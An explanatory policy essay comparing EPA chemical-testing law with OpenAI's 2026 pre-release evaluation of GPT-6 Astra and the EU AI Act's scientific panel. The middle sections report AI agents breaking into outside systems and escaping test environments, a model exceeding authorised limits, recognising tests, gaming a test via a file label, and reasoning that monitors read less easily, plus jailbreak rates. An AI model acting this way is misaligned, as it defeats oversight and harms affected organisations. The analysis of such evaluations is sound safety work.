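GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that EPA had received full results for only 22 chemicals since 1976. Many more tests were on the way, since EPA was supervising programmes for 151 chemicals by June 1991. At that point it had reviewed 16 of the 22:

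| Result of EPA's review | Chemicals |
| --- | --- |
| No harmful effects, no further action | 7 |
| Harmful effects but little exposure, no further action | 1 |
| Harmful effects, referred to other agencies or EPA offices | 4 |
| More tests planned | 2 |
| Waiting for tests already under way | 2 |

At least five of the 16 chemicals had harmful effects, so the committee was choosing well enough to make the tests worthwhile. The seven negative results were also useful because they let EPA turn to other chemicals.

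EPA did much less with test results that showed harm. GAO named three chemicals that EPA considered dangerous but had not regulated. One was cyclohexanone, which is used to make nylon and to which an estimated 839,000 workers were exposed. EPA had decided that none of the three posed a "significant" or "unreasonable" risk, the terms used in the Act, but it had no criteria for either term.

The Act did have a fast track for urgent results. If data suggested a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, gene mutations or birth defects, EPA had 180 days to start acting or explain why the risk was not unreasonable. In 1979 a senior official planned to set the threshold high enough to exclude most of the cancer-causing chemicals EPA might regulate. Without criteria for what qualified, nobody could tell whether EPA was reserving the fast track for the worst cases or not using it.

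Some test results were delayed or never reached the agencies that could use them. In March 1989 an EPA official drafted a memo saying his division would send the cyclohexanone data to the agencies responsible for workers' safety, but EPA did not send the data until May 1991. EPA's project manager for another chemical, 2-ethylhexanoic acid, said staff had forgotten about it from late 1988 until August 1990. His office had no system for tracking chemicals under review. The National Toxicology Program, a government testing body, never received EPA's results on a common solvent and spent about $500,000 on similar tests.

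GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990) found that poor attendance by committee members left the committee without important data. EPA and the committee had together identified for testing less than 1 percent of the 60,000 chemicals then in use.

### Evidence before testing

Before EPA could require a test, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find one of two other things:

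- the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or
- companies produce it in substantial quantities, and there is or may be substantial exposure or release.

The first of these was circular, because EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide it. Suppose that 10 of 100 untested solvents are harmful but nothing indicates which ones. The group clearly deserves testing, but EPA may have no evidence that any particular solvent is dangerous.

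EPA sometimes reasoned this way itself. The committee had recommended studying disease among people exposed to acetonitrile, another solvent. In 1982 EPA declined to require the study because it found no documented health hazard on which to base it, but promised to reconsider if animal tests showed a hazard.

EPA could avoid this problem by using the second finding, which required evidence of exposure but not of harm. This worked best for chemicals made in large quantities. But EPA needed data to show exposure, and companies held much of it. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) records that EPA's exposure data were not complete enough for the committee's needs.

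The makers of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, an ingredient in paint driers and synthetic lubricants, contested both findings. They said that too few people were exposed for the risk to be unreasonable, and they disputed a study that found harm to rat fetuses. EPA thought that about 400 workers might be exposed. It argued that the chemical could reach their skin, because an industry survey showed that workers did not always wear gloves. The companies sued in December 1986, after EPA issued its test rule.

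A court refused to suspend the tests and ruled for EPA in October 1988. By then the test results were available and showed that the chemical harmed pregnant rats. EPA's own laboratory also found more deaths among the offspring, and abnormalities such as missing tails and fused ribs in the survivors. EPA won partly because it already had a limited study to cite. It would have had more difficulty defending a test requirement for a chemical that nobody had studied, although such a chemical would have needed testing more.

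### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act amended the law in June 2016. EPA can now order a company to run tests without first writing a rule. If it needs data to evaluate a chemical's risks or to review a new chemical, it must explain that need but no longer has to show that the chemical may be dangerous. For chemicals EPA has already chosen to examine, this largely solves the problem of needing evidence of danger before requiring the tests that would provide it.

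The amended law also requires EPA to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority. High-priority chemicals go on to a full risk evaluation, while low-priority ones do not need one for now. In March 2019, EPA listed 40 candidates and planned to put 20 in each group (National Law Review, 2019).

If EPA still has too little information to call a chemical low priority by the deadline, it must call the chemical high priority. This is a better rule than the NRC's 2007 plan, which could exclude a reactor issue because nobody could judge its importance without long-term study.

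Each step now has a deadline:

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Sort a chemical into high or low priority | 9 to 12 months |
| Evaluate the risks of a high-priority chemical | 3 years, plus up to 6 months |
| Propose restrictions if the risk is unreasonable | 1 year after the evaluation |
| Issue the final restrictions | 2 years after the evaluation, with limited extensions |

Under this timetable, EPA should have finished evaluating 1,2-dichloropropane by mid-2023, but the draft came out more than three years later. Congress had fixed the gap in the 1976 law by setting deadlines for the later steps, but EPA can miss those too. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reported that the agency was trying a faster approach to its overdue evaluations.

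### Is the testing committee still working?

The Interagency Testing Committee still exists in law but looks dormant, although it may have met without publishing anything. In April 2026, EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee* page still described it as meeting every six months. The committee's last known report, EPA's *Seventy-Fourth Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2021), came from a meeting in May 2020. At two reports a year since October 1977, the committee would have published about 98 by now.

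The committee's list remained useful for collecting existing studies. Safety+Health's *EPA final rule sets reporting requirements for 50 chemicals* describes a rule that made companies submit unpublished health and safety studies from the past decade. EPA could require this because the committee had put the 50 chemicals on its list. They included the 20 that EPA had designated as high priority. Asking for existing studies first makes sense because it costs much less than a new test and may make one unnecessary. The European Union can also demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models.

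### New chemicals and the 90-day review

An existing chemical normally stays on sale while EPA studies it. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical. Under the 1976 law, the company could start if EPA did nothing in that time. Since 2016, EPA has had to make a finding first. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start. If it finds that there is too little information, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until the company provides the data.

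Such an order can work as an interim measure. EPA might allow limited production, for example, on the condition that workers wear gloves.

The notice does not have to include toxicity tests. A GAO report, summarized in EPOnline's *Options Exist to Improve EPA's Ability To Manage Its Chemical Review Program* (2005), found that companies usually did not run such tests voluntarily, so EPA had to predict a chemical's toxicity and the likely exposure. EPA still has to predict much within 90 days, or request data and wait for it.

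The different rules for new and existing chemicals also favour those already on the market. An untested solvent from the 1960s can remain on sale, while a replacement with equally little data faces restrictions. If the replacement is safer, these restrictions do harm by delaying the switch to it.

EPA rarely finishes its new-chemical reviews on time. A 2023 GAO report found that it completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days, according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. In January 2026, Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, told a House subcommittee that more than 80 percent of active reviews had passed the deadline and 60 percent had lasted over a year (Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026)).

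The council's figures are shares of the cases still open, which can make an agency look slower than it is. Suppose EPA receives 100 notices a year, finishes 90 of them in 60 days, and takes three years on each of the other ten. At any time, about 15 quick cases and 30 slow ones are open. Around 28 of these 45 cases, or 61 percent, are past 90 days, even though EPA finishes 90 percent of all notices on time. GAO's figure does not have this problem, and it shows that the delays are real.

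### The proposals of 2026

Republicans in Congress signalled during 2025 that they wanted to amend the law, and in early 2026 they released draft bills in both chambers. The House draft of 15 January would require EPA to assign a health assessor to each new chemical within ten days, meet the company within 30, and explain any missed deadline. EPA would fast-track chemicals that certain other countries had approved, and give priority to new chemicals that replace more harmful ones or ease shortages of critical materials. It would consider only the uses the company had named, instead of all the uses the agency could reasonably foresee.

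The Senate draft would sort reviews into tiers, with faster approval for some chemicals, and would add exemptions for those with low production or low expected releases. It would also weaken a requirement that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, so that the chemical need only be "not likely to present" one. The main 90-day review already uses the weaker wording, so this change presumably applies to exemptions from that review.

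The industry argues that delays lead companies to introduce new chemicals abroad. White said 70 percent of her association's members had done so because of the delays. John Carey of the fragrance company dsm-firmenich told the subcommittee that notices had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. The drop could mean companies are giving up on EPA, but it also leaves EPA with far fewer new cases, so the volume of notices can't explain why reviews are still slow.

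Health groups think the drafts would allow more chemicals onto the market with too little data. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, testified that EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016, including exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based chemicals. She calls the House proposals "alarming" in The New Lede's *Hearing underscores partisan rift over GOP proposal to loosen chemical safety rules*. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

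The early meetings and written explanations in the House draft would pose little risk to safety, and giving priority to safer substitutes could reduce harm. Limiting EPA's review to the uses a company names is much riskier. A manufacturer has little reason to name a use that would complicate its application, and other companies may later put the chemical in products the manufacturer never considered. Faster reviews of fewer uses would also make EPA's record on deadlines look better, even if the agency knew less about each chemical it approved.

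## GPT-6 Astra: which questions were settled before release in 2026

OpenAI used rules it had written to decide which safety questions to settle before it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable AI model, in September 2026. Unlike the maker of a new chemical, it did not need a finding from a regulator before release.

Those rules are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before Astra, OpenAI had never rated a model Critical.

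### From 7 August to 3 September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's abilities.

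This was a hold for prior study combined with an interim measure. OpenAI needed the interim measure because it was already running Astra internally, and an accident could happen before any customer used the model. In this respect, an unreleased model is riskier than an unlicensed reactor.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, cited the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Ten days later, the company restarted a large training run it had held back. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

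The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak cyber defence programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

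### The tests before release

Most of the public evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report the company published on the day the rollout began. In this table, italics mark details missing from the card.

| Question | Who tested it | Outside testers' access | Interim measure | Left for later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber ability | OpenAI; Irregular, a security company | Isolated test systems; *which safeguards were on* | Strongest functions for a small group only | Wider access for defenders; *date* |
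| Biological misuse | OpenAI; SecureBio, a nonprofit | Several pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse | Refusals, filters, account bans; special access for vetted researchers | Laboratory studies with people; better tests for the Critical level; *dates* |
| Staying within authorised limits | OpenAI; Apollo Research; UK AI Security Institute | Apollo: near-final version for three days. UK institute: simulations; *test dates* | Automatic monitoring that can stop a task | Whether Astra acted differently because it recognised a simulation |
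| Whether its reasoning can be monitored | OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute | Raw reasoning, limited time; *how long* | Monitors that see actions as well as reasoning | The UK institute's tests on longer tasks; *how much further decline OpenAI would accept* |

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Testers usually try to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. They often switch filters off to measure ability, because a blocked answer can hide an ability, and switch them back on to test the safeguards.

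Breaking into a browser shows that a model has that ability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because the model may only have needed better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats its ability scores as a lower bound.

### Cyber ability

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of that score may have come from memory, since in one task Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unreported flaws.

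OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular's results were a little less alarming than OpenAI's. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had supplied source code and up to 64 helper agents, which may partly explain why OpenAI's results were more alarming. Since the definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower rating. It chose the more cautious rating, which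 the browser test alone seems to justify.

It is harder to check whether the August promise of government testing was kept. The card's section on cyber ability reports no results from a government agency, although one may have tested the model privately.

Restricting access greatly limited what users could do. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completed 92 percent. The restriction works only if other users cannot bypass it, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals. Without any filters, Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

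That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be:

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent. Filters also check customers' requests and the model's answers. Four private organisations tried to defeat the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is better evidence than the refusal rate because it covers the safeguards that attackers would face.

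### Biological misuse

One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to get without laboratory experience. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 percent, which is below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning line. But it refused some of the questions, and counting those refusals as correct raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90 percent.

OpenAI was right to use the higher score, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone might later find a way past the refusal. Astra exceeded the warning line on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful, but as a precaution it treated the model as High and kept the corresponding safeguards.

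For the Critical level, OpenAI asked whether Astra could help an expert create a new biological threat. It used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI had set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

It also retired two older tests. In one, some versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out how many answers were correct. The other scored designs against a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. Those are good reasons to replace a test, but the company that wanted to release the model was also choosing which tests counted and what score was too high.

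In a partial check by SecureBio, Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two knowledge tests and roughly matched or fell below GPT-5.6 Sol on two others. With safeguards on, Astra refused 83 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99 to 95 percent.

### Authorised limits and readable reasoning

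Astra writes out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Another AI system can monitor this reasoning and Astra's actions for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions.

Astra exceeded its authorised limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but it made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

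Both results are hard to interpret because Astra's outputs often express a suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found this in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo had three days for testing and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

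Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would exceed its limits in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it exceed its limits in only 0.1 percent of runs, a twentieth of the true rate. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had said it suspected a test, but this check could miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down.

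A bad result could also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. Astra might have attacked targets in AISI's simulations partly because it had detected that the targets were not real. AISI began follow-up experiments to find out whether this was the case.

The monitors face a related problem. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Much of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

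OpenAI used its answer to each of these questions to support its answer to the other. It relied on monitoring as the interim measure in case Astra exceeded its limits. When the reasoning became harder to monitor, OpenAI said Astra's better behaviour in tests still made it confident about release. If the model recognises many of the tests and reveals less of its reasoning, both arguments weaken.

They do not collapse, because monitors that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, and OpenAI uses the kind that sees both for its customers. But this monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it.

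OpenAI has said it will not accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model behaves well. The card does not specify that limit, and PRDC's permit for the Fermi reactor had the same weakness.

### The UK AI Security Institute's part

AISI is a government body founded in 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it has helped companies fix weaknesses in AI systems before they were widely used. AISI describes its work with OpenAI as voluntary.

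The system card says AISI had limited time to study Astra's reasoning, but does not say when AISI tested the model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that AISI used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. AISI's results therefore describe the model's own tendencies, without the added protection in the version an ordinary customer would have used.

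OpenAI included a summary of AISI's findings in the card on 3 September. AISI published its own post on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. The post compared Astra's unauthorised behaviour with that of earlier OpenAI models, which the summary had not done. Early customers could therefore read about the problem AISI had found and OpenAI's view that Astra was its most aligned model, but not AISI's comparison, which suggested otherwise. AISI may not have finished the comparison when the card came out.

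Testing can also cause harm. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI said the test began on 25 July and that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rest involved another company's models. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access while the model developers' cyber filters were off.

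AISI gave Astra no real network access in its simulations of unauthorised behaviour. This was safer, but it made the artificial setting easier for Astra to detect. A more realistic test can provide better evidence but also do more damage, as at Fermi in 1966. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made since July and the work that remained.

### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI's main argument is that defenders need advanced models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Withholding Astra from everyone would have delayed those repairs. Releasing it first to approved defenders, under strict safeguards, provides some of the benefit early, and OpenAI can relax the restrictions as it learns which ones block legitimate work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted.

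This is a good argument about cyber ability, because OpenAI can give some functions to one group and withhold them from another. It also runs the model on its own computers, so it can restrict access again if something goes wrong, although it cannot undo an attack that has happened.

The staged release helped much less with the question, raised in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, of what happens when a model becomes more capable while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Ordinary customers were due to get Astra within days, and its reasoning was just as hard to monitor when they used it as when the first organisations did. A longer first stage, limited to a few closely watched organisations, would have given OpenAI some time to answer the question before the wider release.

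### Who sorted the questions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the group also reports to a safety committee of the board.

OpenAI did have legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and under European law, which gives officials their own powers over such models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these duties, but when OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

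One objection to this arrangement is that the developer sorted its own questions. OpenAI chose most of the tests, the scores that counted as dangerous, the outside testers and the release date, and it stood to earn money from the release. Even an honest company could read ambiguous evidence too favorably in that position, just as the AEC could have when judging PRDC's finished reactor.

OpenAI's record with Astra is better than that criticism might suggest. It gave the model its highest danger rating, delayed parts of the work, and published outsiders' findings that made the model look worse. But these steps were largely voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure could choose differently.

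No statutory committee reviewed the release. A body like the ACRS could not have stopped it, but would have published its advice before the decision. The public received the detailed evidence on Astra the day the rollout began. Nobody had to explain in advance why Apollo's three days were enough, or why the release could not wait for AISI to finish its tests on longer tasks.

A committee with permission to read the full report on Astra's safeguards could also have published its conclusions without the sensitive details. OpenAI published only a summary because the rest might help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the main document behind the decision.

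A committee would probably have agreed with OpenAI about Astra's cyber ability, because the evidence was strong and the restrictions matched the danger. It would have had more reason to object on monitoring, but it could have accepted the release while asking OpenAI to set a limit on further decline and a date for finishing the missing tests.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began revising its safety claims soon after the release. On 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, stressing that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

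Later that month OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an incident in a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to events over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

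On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI had left part of this question open when it released the original Astra. By shelving the new model, the company showed that it was willing to act on a bad test result, even at a commercial cost. The decision also made the unfinished work on the original more urgent, since people were already using that model. It doesn't show that the original was unsafe, because the two models may behave differently. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the card about "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs continuously has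 more opportunities to exceed its limits than one that answers a single request, so the same failure rate could cause more harm.

On 12 October AISI published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need, and said how it would work with industry and others to develop them.

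## The European Union's scientific panel on AI models

No statutory committee reviewed Astra before its release, although the European Union had just set one up. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the 60 members of a scientific panel of independent experts under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office enforces those duties. The panel advises the AI Office, and national authorities can also ask for its help.

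The panel is an advisory committee like the ACRS, but the EU does not license AI models, so the panel has no applications to review before a model is released. Its members have to spot a problem themselves or wait for the AI Office to ask them about one.

### Sixty seats and national quotas

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest.

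The Commission chooses members from people who answer a public call. If suitable candidates apply, it must take at least one and at most three from each EU country, and from each non-EU country in the European Economic Area. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed for the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have a qualified candidate. He wanted people who had tested advanced models while working outside the companies that build them.

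Going by the nationalities on the European Commission's list, about 50 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths quota, which requires at least 48. That is close to the minimum, so the quota may have kept some experts out. But the list includes well-known AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and the members' fields include model evaluation and cyber risk, so Zenner's worst fear doesn't seem to have come true.

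The panel is less separate from its regulator than the ACRS, which has its own permanent staff. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat. Members who lead or contribute to a task earn a fee only if the AI Office requested the task. They may start work on their own initiative at any time, but they are not paid for it, including work on a warning the AI Office might not welcome.

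### Three readers and thirty-one votes

For each task, the Commission can appoint a lead panel member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. Before the rapporteur can request documents from a developer, at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) must authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary.

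The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

This protects trade secrets but makes the panel's main power, the qualified alert, awkward to use. A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office, and it needs the votes of a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. At most three of those 31 will have read the confidential documents, so at least 28 have to rely on what their colleagues can tell them.

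### The qualified alert, step by step

The panel may issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" one of two things, according to the text of the law in RGPD's *Article 90*:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer.

The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

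An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can also include evidence that members gathered themselves (ai-act-law.eu). Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.

Before taking any measure, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then use three kinds of power.

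| Step | What it requires | Can it happen at once? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel issues an alert | Reason to suspect a risk, and a majority vote | Yes |
| Commission demands documents | A stated purpose, legal basis and deadline | Yes |
| Commission evaluates the model | Access to the model and people who can test it | It can start at once, but this is the study |
| Commission tells the company to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern | No |
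| Commission restricts or withdraws the model | A judgment that this is necessary and appropriate | In law, yes |

The low threshold for an alert is sensible. Members only have to explain why they suspect a model is dangerous, and the Commission can do the expensive study afterwards. But the model normally stays on the market during that study, as an old chemical does while the EPA reviews it. The Commission could restrict the model temporarily, but it would probably hesitate to do so before it had its own test results.

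The AI Office can also close an alert without acting on it. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. This is backwards, since an alert needs the support of a majority of the panel and a request needs only a third. The AI Office could publish a response to each alert, as the NRC's staff do for the ACRS, without giving up any of its authority.

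### Reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days

A second set of rules, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, sorts incidents that have already happened. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

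The Code gives a developer a fixed time to send the AI Office a first report, counted from the day it learns that its model was involved in harm. The developer does not have to be certain that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
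| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

These deadlines depend more on urgency than on severity. A death is worse than most cybersecurity breaches but has a longer deadline, presumably because a cyberattack may still be spreading and a quick warning can protect others.

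An incident can move from one class to another. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its AI agent has broken into an electricity company. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report is due by 6 March. On 4 March, engineers discover that the agent also damaged control equipment beyond repair and that part of the grid will be down for months. The incident now belongs in the 2-day class. If the two days run from 1 March, when the developer learned of its model's involvement, the deadline passed on 3 March, before anyone knew about the damage. If they run from the discovery of the damage, the report is still due on 6 March.

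The first reading is closer to the Code's wording, though it would be harsh to punish a company for missing that deadline. A cautious developer would report under the shortest deadline that might apply and correct the report later. If a patient had died in the power cut, the 10-day deadline for reporting a death would not have extended the earlier deadlines.

A larger weakness is that the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer learns of an incident. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She said the Commission was receiving incident reports but they gave it no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Anthropic identified three break-ins by its Claude models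 when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would probably reveal more incidents than shortening the deadline.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

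The first formal requests for information went out in late August. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he is probably right about the title. That title leaves some doubt about how binding the requests were, because elsewhere in the Act a company can ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine for a misleading answer.

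On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about agents escaping human control, models becoming harder to monitor, and self-improving AI systems. Members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had left this question the most open when it released Astra.

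Virkkunen said these questions went out on 6 November, four weeks after the meeting. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the companies about the incidents in October. Four weeks is slow for an urgent question but quick for a new committee, and sending the questions required no formal alert.

By early December, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced a qualified alert, and the Commission had not announced a fine or an evaluation of a model under its new powers. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January.

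Any such case may depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the break-ins. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the Commission could respond to an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, but it could do much less to prevent one, because it could review the developer's precautions only after they had failed.

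### Developers, critics and the time available

Most large developers have accepted the system, at least formally. X signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, arguing in 2025 that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Mätzler describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August. He interprets its requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready.

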